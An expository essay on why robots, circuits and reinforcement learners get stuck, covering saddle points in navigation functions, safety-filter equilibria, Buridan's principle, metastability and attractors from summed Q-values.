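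Borenstein and Koren abandoned potential fields altogether. *The Vector Field Histogram* (1991) explains that the earlier method reduced hundreds of map readings to one direction and one strength, which threw away where the obstacles were. The fluctuations in steering were also hard to suppress. When the robot crossed from one map cell to the next, the push from a cell about half a metre away could jump by 42 per cent. They had to smooth the steering signal, which added delay.

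The vector field histogram divides the robot's surroundings into 72 sectors of 5 degrees and calculates how obstructed each one is. The robot finds the run of sectors below a threshold that is closest to the direction of the goal, and steers for the middle of it. Two posts appear as two peaks with a gap between them, and the robot can drive through the gap. With this method, CARMEL averaged 0.58 metres per second through a field of thin poles about 1.4 metres apart, without knowing in advance where they were.

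CARMEL could still get trapped in dead ends because it considered only its immediate surroundings. Borenstein and Koren describe trapped robots going round in circles or cycling between several traps. CARMEL therefore had a monitor that flagged a trap when the robot could find no open direction on the side it was searching. The robot then slowed down, and a separate planner worked out a new route from the map.

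### Navigation functions

In *Exact robot navigation using cost functions*, Rimon and Koditschek (1988) kept potential fields but looked for one with no traps, which they called a navigation function. It must be smooth, have its only minimum at the goal, and have the same highest value, 1, along the outer wall and the edge of every obstacle. Wherever else the function is level, it must curve clearly upwards or downwards in each direction, so that no flat shelves or grooves can hold the robot.

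For a round workspace containing round obstacles, their formula amounts to

φ = D² / (D²ᵏ + β)^(1/k)

D is again the distance to the goal. The term β is the product of one factor for the outer wall and one for each obstacle, and each factor falls to zero at its own boundary. The function is therefore 0 at the goal, where D is 0, 1 at every boundary, where β is 0, and between 0 and 1 everywhere else.

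The whole number k works like a weight on reaching the goal. If k is too small, the landscape can still contain traps. As k increases, the level points other than the goal move towards the boundaries. Rimon and Koditschek proved that, once k is large enough, each of these points has a direction along the nearby boundary in which the ground doesn't rise, so none of them is a local minimum. How large k must be depends on the layout of the obstacles.

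The remaining level points are called saddle points. The ground around them slopes down in some directions and up in others, as at a mountain pass. A robot can stop exactly on one, but almost any disturbance will start it moving downhill again.

No choice of smooth landscape can remove the saddles. Suppose a loop of string surrounds an obstacle, and each point on the string moves as the robot would from there. If the robot reached the goal from every starting point, the whole string would gather at the goal without crossing the obstacle. A closed loop around an obstacle can't do that, so the robot must fail to reach the goal from at least one starting point. This applies to any rule under which the robot's velocity depends only on its position and changes continuously with it. In the plane, a navigation function has at least one saddle for each obstacle.

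A robot still reaches its goal from almost every starting point. In the plane, the starting points that lead to a given saddle all lie on a curve. Robots that start on one side of the curve pass the obstacle on the left, and those that start on the other side pass it on the right. A curve has no area, so a robot placed at random has zero probability of starting on one. A robot that starts very close to the curve will eventually leave the saddle, though slowly.

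The guarantee requires the robot to know, before it moves, where the goal is, how large the workspace is, and the position and radius of every obstacle. The obstacles also must not touch one another or the outer wall. CARMEL knew where its goal was but discovered the poles only as it drove.

*Exact Robot Navigation Using Artificial Potential Functions* (1992) extends the method to more complicated shapes by mathematically deforming them into discs. It states that a navigation function exists for any robot and obstacle course. A U-shaped wall can in principle be bent into a disc, so the trap in the worked example comes from the formula, not the wall. But according to Northwestern University, people know how to compute navigation functions only for a limited class of systems. *Feedback-Based Mobile Robot Navigation in 3-D Environments Using Artificial Potential Functions* (2026) takes the same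 approach in three dimensions. There are still saddles, and the robot is guaranteed to reach the goal from almost every starting point.

### Safety filters and the resting points they create

Many recent robots use a separate filter for safety instead of adding it to the sum. A controller works out a command for reaching the goal, and the filter changes that command only as much as safety requires. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) lists adaptive cruise control, two-legged walking and aircraft flight among the uses.

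The usual filter uses a control barrier function h, which is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. The filter allows only commands under which h falls no faster than α × h per second, where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. If h is the distance to a wall in metres and α is 1, a robot 2 metres away may approach at up to 2 metres per second, and a robot 0.1 metres away at up to 0.1 metres per second. The filter picks the allowed command closest to the original.

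This gives safety strict priority, since no pull towards the goal, however strong, can cause a collision. But a robot with this filter can still get stuck, because it chooses the best permitted movement at each moment without considering where that leads.

A round obstacle of radius 1.5 metres has its centre 3 metres north of a robot's goal. The robot approaches from farther north, and its controller drives it straight toward the goal at 1 metre per second for every metre of distance. At the northernmost point of the obstacle, the command is to drive south at 4.5 metres per second. That would take the robot straight into the obstacle, so the closest command the filter permits is to stand still. The filter has created a resting point that the original controller did not have.

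This resting point is a saddle. If the robot is 10 degrees round the obstacle from the northernmost point, the commanded velocity has a component of about 0.5 metres per second along the surface, away from the resting point, so the robot slides round the obstacle and reaches the goal.

If the designer makes the controller correct east–west errors six times as strongly as north–south ones, the robot 10 degrees round the obstacle gets a strong command to line up with the goal, which sends it back towards the northernmost point at about 0.8 metres per second. The resting point is now stable, so any robot that reaches the surface within about 66 degrees of it slides back and stays there, although the way round is open on both sides.

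Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, found this result with the same obstacle and weights. Their controller differs slightly from a pure filter, because it can relax the requirement to make progress towards the goal but incurs a penalty for doing so. In their simulation, even a robot that started 4 metres east and 4 metres north of the goal failed to reach it.

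The test for stability compares how sharply the goal's cost and the obstacle's surface curve at the resting point. In this example, the point is stable if the sideways weight exceeds the strength of the pull there divided by the obstacle's radius, which is 4.5 / 1.5 = 3. A weight of 6 meets this condition, but a weight of 1 does not. A flat wall counts as a circle of infinite radius, so any sideways weight above zero holds the robot against it, as happened at the back wall of the U.

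To fix this, Reis and colleagues rotate the goal's attractive field around the goal as the robot moves, so that the pull never points straight into the obstacle. They proved that this leaves no resting points on the obstacle's surface, and every robot in their simulations reached the goal. The string argument does not rule out this result, because the robot's movement depends on the current rotation as well as its position.

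### What the 2025 and 2026 results add

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that a pure filter creates resting points only on the boundary of the safe region, and that changing α neither moves nor removes them. For a robot in the plane and an obstacle of limited size, the number of these points is always odd, and if there are 2l − 1, then l are saddles. The round obstacle fits this formula. With equal weights it has one resting point, a saddle. With weights of 6 and 1 it has three, the stable one at the northernmost point and a saddle about 66 degrees away on each side.

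The designer can therefore sometimes remove a trap by changing the controller without changing the filter. In *Characterization of the Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Planar Systems*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues show that for round and elliptical obstacles, a robot that can push itself in every direction always has a goal-seeking controller that leaves only a single saddle. But Mestres and colleagues also give an example with an obstacle that curves inwards, where a stable resting point exists whichever stabilising controller the designer picks.

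Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) automate the tuning in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*. Their program simulates the robot from many starting points, penalises paths that end far from the goal, and adjusts the controller and the filter together. In simulated obstacle courses, this removed stable resting points without letting the robot leave the safe region. They note that a single unstable resting point is the best a designer can expect around an obstacle, which agrees with the string argument.

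A filtered system can also fail without coming to rest. In *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems*, Kiss, Mestres and colleagues (2026) studied a system with two variables, such as position and speed, and a single straight limit. Without the filter, the controller returns the system to its target from every starting point. With the filter, it still does so for any value of α if movement along the limit dies away while the filter is active. If that movement grows, the filter creates a saddle point on the limit, and the system returns to its target from only some starting points.

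When the original system tends to swing and α is small, those starts lie inside a closed loop around the target. A system that starts just outside the loop moves farther and farther away without ever breaking the safety limit, so a designer who checks only for collisions would not notice the problem. In one example, the loop exists when α is 0.20 and disappears when α rises above about 0.30, although some starts still fail to recover.

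*Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) avoids the conflict by building the limit into the goal-seeking controller, so the filter never has to step in. The system stays safe and returns to its target. This works for linear systems, in which doubling the state and the command doubles the response. It can't work from every starting point for a robot that has to get around an obstacle, because the string argument applies to any smooth controller for that robot.

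### Crowds and other robots

A robot that plans ahead can also stop in a crowd. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, called this the freezing robot problem. The robot predicts where each pedestrian might be over the next few seconds and looks for a path that avoids all those places. In a dense crowd there may be no such path, so the robot stands still or makes needless detours.

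Suppose two people are walking towards a robot 0.6 metres wide, with a gap of 2 metres between them. For every second it predicts ahead, the robot allows for each person drifting up to half a metre into the gap. In this worst case, the gap is only as wide as the robot after 1.4 seconds. If the robot needs 3 seconds to reach the gap, it finds no safe way through and stops, although the people might well have left it plenty of room.

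More accurate predictions help when uncertainty is the only obstacle, but Trautman and Krause argued that they are not enough. If people are only half a metre apart, the robot finds no way through even if it knows exactly where each person would walk if it weren't there. Pedestrians turn their shoulders or step aside, and expect others to do the same. Trautman and Krause therefore had the robot predict everyone's movements jointly, with people and robot making room for each other. But a robot that counts on someone stepping aside may hit a person who hasn't seen it.

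Robots can also block one another. Suppose two robots meet head-on, each heading for a goal behind the other. The goals pull with a strength of 1, and the robots repel each other with a strength of 4/s², where s is the distance between them. They stop 2 metres apart, where these forces balance. On open ground this balance point is a saddle, because if the robots are slightly offset to opposite sides of the line, the repulsion pushes them farther apart sideways and they pass. In a narrow corridor, the walls push both robots back to the middle, which makes the balance point stable. Safety filters produce the same standoff, because each robot's direct path to its goal runs through the other robot.

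One robot could back out to a wider spot and let the other pass, but each step back raises the sum it is trying to lower. *Coordinated Navigation of Multiple Independent Disk-Shaped Robots* (Karagöz, Bozma and Koditschek, 2014) instead uses a single potential function for the positions of all the robots. One robot's retreat can then lower the total if it lets the other through. The method requires perfect sensing, perfect motor control, and shared central computation. If the corridor has no spot wide enough for two robots, no method can make them swap places.

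## Near-ties and the time a decision takes

The closer an agent starts to an unstable tie, the longer it takes to leave it. Two robots that meet head-on in the open eventually get past each other, but if they are almost exactly in line, they stay face to face for a while first. The traditional example is Buridan's ass, usually described as a hungry donkey midway between two identical bales of hay.

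### Buridan's ass and picking without a reason

The problem is much older than Buridan. Anaximander argued that the Earth stays where it is because nothing pushes it one way more than another. Aristotle replied that, by the same reasoning, a man who is equally hungry and thirsty, and equally far from food and drink, would have to stay put and starve, which he thought absurd. The Persian thinker al-Ghazali imagined a man who wants two identical dates but can take only one. Champagne (2015), in *Don't Be an Ass*, quotes al-Ghazali's conclusion that people must have some capacity to differentiate between two similar things, since the man will obviously take one.

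Jean Buridan, who taught in Paris in the fourteenth century, never wrote about the donkey. He held that the will can put off a choice when it is unclear which option is better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Buridan*, later critics probably invented the donkey to mock this view, since a donkey that uses its freedom to keep deferring dies. The encyclopedia's *Notes to John Buridan* trace the joke to at least 1597, when it appeared in a logic text.

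Spinoza accepted that a person in perfect balance would starve, and said he didn't know whether to call such a person a man or an ass. Leibniz denied that perfect balance ever occurs, because perceptions too small to notice always favor one option. Champagne objects that Leibniz has no evidence for these perceptions and brings them in only to save the principle that every choice has a sufficient reason.

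Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser gave a simpler answer in their 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing". A person chooses when they take something because they prefer it, and picks when they have no preference among the options. Their standard example of picking is a shopper who takes one of many identical cans from a supermarket shelf. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds in "Picking vs. Choosing" that picking is often better because it is easier.

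*God's problem of multiple choice* (2005) points out that the donkey has a third option, which is to starve between the bales. Either bale is far better than that, so the donkey has a reason to eat but no reason to choose one bale over the other. According to *The Concept of Picking*, an agent then has to fall back on some causal process that has nothing to do with reasons. For a machine, this could be a coin flip or a rule to take the first option on the list.

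This is a good answer to whether a rational agent may eat either bale. It doesn't settle whether the agent will start eating in time, because picking is a physical process and takes a while.

### How long a small lead takes to grow

Let x be the lead of one option over the other, where 0 is an exact tie and 1 is a finished decision. Close to an unstable tie, the lead typically grows in proportion to its own size. If it starts at x₀ and grows at a rate of λ per second, then after t seconds it is

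x(t) = x₀ × e^(λt)

and it reaches 1 after

T = ln(1/x₀) / λ

With λ at 1 per second, a lead of one millionth takes 13.8 seconds to become a decision, and a lead ten times smaller takes only 2.3 seconds longer. Doubling λ halves these times, but an exact tie lasts forever at any λ.

Suppose the starting lead is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent is still undecided at time t if its starting lead was below e^(−λt), which has probability e^(−λt).

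| Starting lead | Time to decide (s) | Chance of starting this close or closer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 0.000000001 | 20.7 | 1 in a billion |

The average decision takes one second. Long delays need a very close start, and very close starts are rare.

The earlier example of an agent between two attracting goals 20 metres apart follows the same pattern. If the agent's speed in metres per second equals the net pull, its distance from the midpoint at first grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4 per second. The agent reaches a goal in about 4 seconds if it starts 1 metre off centre, about 21 seconds if it starts a millimetre off, and about 38 seconds if it starts a thousandth of a millimetre off.

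### Lamport's argument

These figures depend on a particular growth law. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, argued that no physical mechanism can guarantee a decision by a fixed deadline, whatever law it follows. His argument goes like this:

1. Put the bales at positions 0 and 1, and start the donkey at some position x between them. Let A(x) be its position at the deadline.
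2. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so A(0) = 0 and A(1) = 1.
3. The donkey is a physical system, so A is continuous. This means that a small enough change in where it starts makes only a small change in where it is at the deadline.
4. A continuous function that goes from 0 to 1 takes every value in between. Some starting position therefore leaves the donkey halfway between the bales at the deadline, and starting positions close to that one leave it nearly halfway.
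5. So there is a whole range of starting positions from which the donkey reaches neither bale in time. Since the argument works for any deadline, it works for one long enough for the donkey to starve.

The argument shows that the range exists but not how wide it is. In the growth example, the range is all starting leads below e^(−λt), so it narrows quickly as the deadline gets later but never disappears.

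Lamport's more worrying example is a driver who stops at a railway crossing without a gate and goes on when it is safe. A driver who reaches the stop sign long before the train will be across when the train arrives, while one who reaches it after the train will still be on the near side. If the car's position when the train arrives depends continuously on when the driver reaches the sign, some time in between puts the car in the middle of the track. Because the track has width, a range of times puts the car on it. The driver would experience this as indecision, starting across, hesitating, and perhaps going back and forth between the brake and the accelerator.

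A gate makes it less likely that a train will hit a hesitating driver but can't rule it out, because the gate may come down on the car and slow it just enough to leave it in the train's path. A driver who resolved never to cross ahead of any train would have nothing left to decide and so would be safe, but drivers won't wait at a crossing for a train that is still an hour away.

Some agents can avoid an accident by giving up the deadline for their decision. A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road has to go left or right before reaching it, so some starting positions lead to a crash. If the driver slows down more when the car is pointed more directly at the tree, the car can always stop in time. The driver may then wait in front of the tree for a long time without choosing a side, but this is much better than hitting it.

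Having more directions to choose from doesn't help an agent that can't stop. Lamport considers an aeroplane that can pass a balloon on the left, on the right, above, below or anywhere in between. Suppose planes that start far enough to any one side of the balloon, including above or below, pass it on that side. Continuity still implies that some starting positions end in a collision, for much the same reason as in the string argument about robots and obstacles.

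### Default actions, noise and other proposed escapes

Adding a default action doesn't solve this problem, though people often suggest it. If the driver's rule is to stop whenever it is hard to tell whether there is time to cross, the driver must still decide whether it is hard to tell, and that decision has its own borderline cases. Lamport points out that the proof assumes nothing about how the driver decides, so adding another rule can't get around it.

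A 2008 newspaper article similarly proposed deciding elections by coin toss whenever the vote was very close. Lamport mentions it in his note on the history of *Buridan's Principle*. He doesn't regard vote counting as an exact instance of the principle, but the proposal has a similar flaw, because the candidates would go to court over whether the vote was close enough for a coin toss.

Lamport argues that noise doesn't rule out the donkey starving by accident. Noise does prevent anyone from starving it on purpose, just as tiny vibrations prevent anyone from balancing a ball on a knife edge. But if the ball lands near the edge by accident, a vibration is as likely to push it back towards the balance point as away from it.

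The growth example shows this. Suppose every agent gets one random nudge at the start, about a thousandth in size and equally likely to go either way. An agent placed exactly at the tie, which would otherwise stay there forever, now typically decides in about 7 seconds. For agents that start at random, the nudge turns some near-ties into clear leads and some small leads into near-ties. These effects cancel, so the chance of being undecided at time t is still e^(−λt). Noise is therefore a good remedy if something keeps putting agents exactly at the tie, but it makes almost no difference if their starting points are already spread out.

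Another objection is that some devices have only two resting states, so they must jump from one to the other rather than change continuously. In *On the Glitch Phenomenon*, Lamport and Palais (2017, written in 1976) answer that the jump appears only when the device has unlimited time. In the growth example, every positive lead ends at one option and every negative lead at the other, so the final outcome jumps at x₀ = 0. But at any given moment, the lead is x₀ × e^(λt), which changes smoothly with x₀.

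In their general proof, the possible inputs form a connected set because an input that leads to one decision can change gradually into an input that leads to the other. The outputs that count as decided by the deadline fall into separate pieces, one for each decision. If the device is continuous, its output changes gradually with the input, so the output can't move from one piece to another without passing through an undecided output.

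The argument depends on real devices being continuous. Lamport and Palais say that continuity follows from fairly natural assumptions if ordinary differential equations describe the device, but they know of no comparable result for partial differential equations. Lamport also examines a quantum device meant to decide within a fixed time by measuring an electron's spin, which always gives one of two results. He finds a small chance that the electron moves so fast that it passes between the two detectors, although he admits that he has no general argument covering every quantum device. James Anderson and Mohamed Gouda showed in 1991 that a computer circuit can hang even without the assumption of continuity.

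No experiment can show that a decision would take forever, because a circuit that is undecided after a week might decide within a year. Lamport therefore reads the principle as a warning that a decision may occasionally take far longer than usual. He reports that a test circuit built to find the borderline inputs can make a device hang for milliseconds when it normally decides within a microsecond.

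There is much less evidence about people. Lamport found two psychological models in which decision time grows without limit as two options become equal, but the researchers had drawn curves through their data as if decision time had a maximum. He suspects that indecision causes some car accidents, but concedes that nobody knows whether this happens once a year or once in an eon, partly because accident investigators don't look for it.

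If the principle applies to people, nobody can guarantee that they will decide before a deadline, however determined they are. This might excuse someone who failed to act in time, such as a lifeguard who froze between two swimmers, more readily than someone who did the wrong thing. The excuse would be hard to use in practice, because the principle doesn't establish how often people freeze this way. If it is rare, fear or carelessness is a more likely explanation for the delay.

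### Metastability in computer circuits

Engineers have much better data on near-ties because these occur in their circuits millions of times a second. A flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, has a stable state for 0, another for 1, and an unstable balance point between them. It copies its input at each tick of the computer's clock. If the input is changing at that moment, the flip-flop may start near its balance point and take a long time to leave it, a condition called metastability.

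Lamport gives the example of a computer that checks before every instruction whether a device such as a keyboard needs attention. The device signals this by raising a voltage from 0 to 5 volts. If the computer checks while the voltage is rising, a wire inside it may end up at 2.5 volts, and some circuits will read this as a 0 and others as a 1. Responding now or one instruction later makes little difference, but errors occur when some circuits act on a 0 and others on a 1.

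For years many engineers refused to believe the problem existed. Charles Molnar, who did early research on it, recalled a reviewer who rejected a paper, saying he was an expert and had never heard of the problem.

Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, calculates how often metastability causes a failure. The difference between two voltages inside a metastable flip-flop grows exponentially, so the formulas above apply with λ = 1/τ, where τ is a time constant that depends on the circuit. The chance that the flip-flop is still metastable after t seconds is e^(−t/τ).

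In Ginosar's example, the clock ticks a billion times a second and the input changes 100 million times a second. The flip-flop is vulnerable for 20 picoseconds, or trillionths of a second, around each tick, so it becomes metastable about two million times a second. The remedy is to have a second flip-flop read the first one a full tick later, by which time the first has almost certainly settled. If τ is 10 picoseconds, the wait lasts 100 time constants, and the expected time between failures is 4 × 10²⁹ years.

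This margin can disappear at low voltage and high temperature. There, τ might be 100 picoseconds, so that a tick lasts only 10 time constants, and the vulnerable window might be 200 picoseconds. Even if the input changes just a thousand times a second, Ginosar's formula then gives a failure about every two minutes. Each extra flip-flop adds a tick of delay, but a third increases the time between failures to about a month, and a fourth increases it to more than a thousand years.

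Kinniment (2009) estimates that a single circuit must wait about 35 time constants to fail only once a century. A chip with a thousand such circuits fails roughly a thousand times as often, so each circuit must wait longer. Metastability remains a routine design problem, and Electronic Design's *Clock Domain Crossing and Synchronizers (Part 1)* (2026) describes it as unavoidable wherever a signal passes between parts of a chip with different clocks.

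Ginosar also describes a spacecraft that had passed a year of tests when its power supply burned out on the ground. The designers had fed one outside signal into two separate synchronising circuits. One settled on 1 and the other on 0, and this inconsistent state switched on too many units at once. Both circuits had settled, so waiting longer would not have prevented the failure. The safe design synchronises the signal once and sends the result to every part that needs it.

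### Near-ties in digital agents

A digital computer makes billions of yes-or-no decisions a second, each in a fixed time. Lamport explains that this doesn't contradict the principle because these decisions normally don't have continuous inputs. Each stored bit is a voltage in one of two separate ranges, and the computer reads it only after the voltage has settled. There is no gradual path from one input to another, so the proof doesn't apply.

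Software therefore takes no longer to compare stored scores of 0.700001 and 0.700000 than scores of 0.9 and 0.1. If the scores are exactly equal, the program can take the first one or flip a coin. The default action that fails for Lamport's driver works here because the program can check for equality in a fixed time, with no borderline cases.

A digital computer still has to handle continuous quantities when it takes in signals from outside. Lamport gives two cases, signals that arrive at arbitrary moments and the conversion of continuous quantities, such as the light falling on a camera, into numbers. A robot at a railway crossing has to turn its distance from the train into a number, and some distances lie on the border between two numbers. But the converter can pick one in far less than a millionth of a second, and either will do. The robot's program can then compare that number with a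 threshold and act. A digital controller therefore still faces near-ties, but they occur in a circuit fast enough to make a missed deadline extremely unlikely.

A digital agent can still be slow over a near-tie if it is programmed to keep working until it knows which option is better. Suppose it estimates each option's value by running simulations with random variation. Telling two options apart generally takes about 100 times as many simulations when the gap between them is ten times smaller. If the gap were zero, the agent would never stop. To prevent this, the program can stop at 10,000 simulations and default to whichever option is ahead. Even if that option is the worse one, the agent loses little, because options it can't separate by then are nearly equal in value.

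A quick comparison also doesn't guarantee a lasting decision. If a robot compares its options 50 times a second using slightly noisy scores, a near-tie can come out differently each time. Every comparison finishes promptly, but the robot has no rule for sticking with a choice, so it starts, stops and starts again like Lamport's driver.

### How a near-tie differs from a stable balance

A near-tie occurs only if an agent happens to start almost evenly balanced between its options, whereas a stable balance point draws in agents from a wide region around it. A donkey in a near-tie will probably move off soon, but an agent near a stable balance point gets closer to it over time.

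Near-ties are therefore mostly a problem when deadlines are short. With λ at 1 per second and random starting leads, about 5 per cent of decisions are unfinished after 3 seconds, and one in 22,000 after 10 seconds. An agent that makes decisions nonstop, with 10 seconds for each, would miss a deadline about once every two and a half days, or about once every 300 years if it had 20 seconds for each.

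These estimates assume that starting leads are spread evenly, but in some situations small leads are common. Kinniment warns that the inputs to a circuit can be "malicious", meaning they keep arriving at exactly the wrong moment. An agent could likewise face frequent near-ties if competing shops match each other's prices, or if a designer tunes two drives to be equally strong. If every starting lead were below one thousandth, about one in 22 decisions would still be unfinished after 10 seconds, instead of one in 22,000.

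An agent in a near-tie needs only more time, a faster increase in the leading option's advantage, or a rule that lets it pick either option. These remedies don't free an agent from a stable balance, and they don't help a reinforcement learner whose summed forecasts give waiting a higher value than going to either bale of hay.

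## Reinforcement learners that sum separately learned values

An agent that plans exactly for a single weighted sum of rewards doesn't wait between two bales of hay. Suppose each bale is worth 1, the agent can reach either in one step, and eating one ends the episode. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, going now is worth 1 and waiting one step before going is worth 0.9, so the agent goes now. The two options tie only if γ is 1, because waiting then doesn't reduce the reward's value.

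Such an agent stays put only if no other action has a higher summed value. A designer who wants it to move anyway has to change the sum.

### Compromises that no weights select

A weighted sum has a different limitation. Suppose a courier robot has three policies, scored on speed and safety. The fast policy scores 10 and 0, the careful one 0 and 10, and the moderate one 4 and 4. If the weight on speed is w and the weight on safety is 1 − w, the totals are:

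| Weight on speed | Fast | Moderate | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.49 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| 0.51 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The moderate policy never has the highest total, because one of the other two always totals at least 5. It is still a legitimate trade-off, since neither of the others beats it on both speed and safety. On a graph of speed against safety, it lies below the straight line joining the other two policies, in a concave part of the trade-off curve. If it scored 6 on both, it would lie above the line and have the highest total for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

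The table also shows that the robot jumps from the most careful policy to the fastest one when w goes from 0.49 to 0.51. A designer can't get a policy in between by adjusting the weight.

Shah and Jeewa found both effects in a standard test in which a submarine looks for treasure. More valuable treasure lies farther away, and each step carries a penalty of 1. The test has ten optimal trade-offs between treasure and steps, all on a concave curve. Training an agent with each of 11 weightings produced only two policies, one that fetched the nearest treasure and one that fetched the farthest. Based on the discounted scores they report, the switch comes when the weight on treasure is about 0.30, so raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 moves the submarine from the nearest treasure to the farthest.

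If the designer cares only about averages over many trips, the robot can flip a coin before each trip to choose between the fast and careful policies. This averages 5 on both objectives, which beats the moderate policy on each. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) notes more generally that the policies a weighted sum can find are enough if the agent may mix them at random. But each trip is still either reckless or slow, which doesn't help someone who wants every trip to be moderately safe.

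Another remedy is to score each policy by its worst weighted shortfall from an ideal point, which is called the Chebyshev method. The ideal here is 10 on both scores. With equal weights, the fast and careful policies each have a worst shortfall of 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the moderate one has 0.5 × 6 = 3, so the moderate one wins. In practice the gain can be small. Shah and Jeewa's Chebyshev agents found three of the ten submarine policies, and in a second test, with three objectives, they found fewer policies than the weighted sums did. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a smoothed version of the method gave the best results on strongly concave curves. The agent also has to estimate the ideal point as it learns.

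The courier robot misses a compromise but does not get stuck, since it completes its deliveries at every weight in the table. It could waver only if something kept moving the weight back and forth across 0.5, as may happen in systems that adjust their weights during training.

### Correct forecasts that add up to a wrong one

Planning exactly for the whole sum is often impractical. Laroche and colleagues used Pac-Boy, a maze game with two ghosts and 75 places where a fruit may appear. A learner that tracks everything must handle about 10²⁸ states. A learner for a single fruit needs only the player's position, which has 76 possible values. One alternative is to train a small learner for each fruit and each ghost, and add up their values when choosing a move.

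Let Q_j(x, a) be the value that drive j's learner gives to action a in state x. The most common way to train it is with the rule

Q_j(x, a) = r_j + γ × max Q_j(x′, a′)

where r_j is the drive's immediate reward, x′ is the next state, and the maximum is over all the actions a′ available there. Each drive's value is therefore correct for an agent that will serve this drive alone from the next step on. Laroche and colleagues call this egocentric planning. The agent then takes the action with the highest weighted sum of these values.

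That maximum causes the problem, because each drive's value assumes that the agent will next take the action best for that drive. The agent can take only one action, so if the drives favour different ones, the sum counts several futures that can't all happen.

In the two-bale example, the drive for each bale gives waiting a value of γ, because the agent could go to that bale on the next step. Each forecast is correct by itself, but the sum is 2γ. Going left scores only 1, because eating ends the episode and the drive for the right bale receives no reward.

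| γ | Go now | Wait, by summed forecasts | Wait once and then go, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

When γ is above 0.5, waiting has the higher score. Waiting leaves the agent in the same state with the same scores, so it waits again and never collects either of the rewards that raised the score for waiting.

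The agent can get stuck even when the bales are unequal. This is its clearest difference from Buridan's ass, which has trouble only when its options are nearly tied. If one bale is worth 3 and the other 1, waiting scores 3γ + γ = 4γ and going to the better bale scores 3, so the agent waits forever when γ exceeds 0.75. For any two goals, the threshold is the larger reward divided by the sum of both. With more goals, the agent can get stuck at a lower γ. If there are ten goals worth 1 each, waiting scores 10γ and going to one of them scores 1, so the agent gets stuck at any γ above 0.1.

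### When a state is an attractor

Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. A state x is an attractor if

max Σ w_j Q_j(x, a) < γ × Σ w_j max Q_j(x, a)

where Σ means adding over all the drives, w_j is the weight of drive j, and each maximum is over the available actions. The left side is the best total the agent can get from any one action. The right side gives every drive its own favourite action, one step late. For the two equal bales, this says 1 < 2γ. They proved that a state meets this condition exactly when the agent would choose to stay there if it could.

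Some attractors are harmless because the agent cannot stay in them. If it had to move left or right at every step, it would reach a bale at once. An attractor can also be a group of states that the agent keeps moving among without completing a goal. An observer might mistake this for exploration or indecision, but the agent is consistently choosing the action with the highest total value.

Laroche and colleagues give two conditions under which no attractor can exist. The first is that no action is ever worse for a drive than losing one turn. In the example with the bales, going left breaks this condition because it destroys the right-hand drive's chance of a reward. If the agent could instead eat the second bale one step after the first, going left would be worth 1 to one drive and γ to the other. The total of 1 + γ is always more than the 2γ for staying put, so the agent would go. Some scheduling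 problems meet the condition because working on one task only delays the others. Navigation problems usually don't, because a step towards one goal may be a step away from another, which loses the agent ground as well as a turn.

The second condition is a limit on the discount factor. If the agent can undo every move, no reward is negative, and n actions are available, there are no attractors as long as

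γ ≤ 1/(n − 1)

With four directions to move in, the limit on γ is 1/3. In a maze where the agent can stay still only by walking into a wall, the limit rises to 1/2, because the wall takes up one of the directions where a goal could be. This restriction is severe because at a γ of 0.4, a reward delayed by ten steps counts for about a ten-thousandth of its value, compared with about a third at 0.9. An agent without attractors keeps making progress towards its goals, but it may pursue them in a poor order.

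### Three fruits, a wall and some random steps

An agent stands with a wall to its south and a fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. It can't move diagonally, so a step towards one fruit takes it farther from the other two. As with the bales, a reward on the next step counts in full.

If the agent steps north, it can eat the northern fruit on its second move, which is worth γ. Each of the other two fruits is now three steps away, so the forecast for each is γ³, and the total is γ + 2γ³. If the agent walks into the wall, it loses a turn without moving, so each of the three forecasts is γ², and the total is 3γ².

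Walking into the wall scores higher than stepping north whenever γ is between 0.5 and 1. At γ = 0.9 the scores are 2.43 and 2.36, so the agent pushes against the wall indefinitely. An exact planner would eat the fruits one after another, which is worth about 1.88 at the same γ. That is less than either of the summed forecasts but much more than the agent's actual return of zero.

Breaking ties at random doesn't help, because 2.43 and 2.36 aren't tied. Occasional random moves help little. If one takes the agent north, next to a fruit, eating the fruit scores 1 + 2 × 0.9⁴, or 2.31, while stepping back south scores 3 × 0.9², or 2.43. The agent therefore returns to the wall unless a second random move takes it to the fruit.

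With enough random actions, the agent eventually reaches a goal by accident. If the agent between the two bales picks one of its three actions at random on one step in ten, it eats after about 15 steps on average. With a γ of 0.9, this is worth about 0.42 at the start, compared with 1 for going to a bale immediately. Laroche and colleagues write that randomness doesn't help. That is right about the agent's preference, which stays the same, but too strong if it means that the agent can never get out.

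### Forecasts that refer to the same future

Separately learned values add up correctly if they all describe the same behaviour. Russell and Zimdars (2003) proposed a way to ensure this in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In their design, each subagent has its own rewards and reports a value for every action, and a central arbitrator takes the action with the highest sum. They showed that the agent as a whole learns the best policy if each subagent uses the Sarsa learning rule, but a suboptimal one if each uses Q-learning, which updates values using the maximum over possible next actions.

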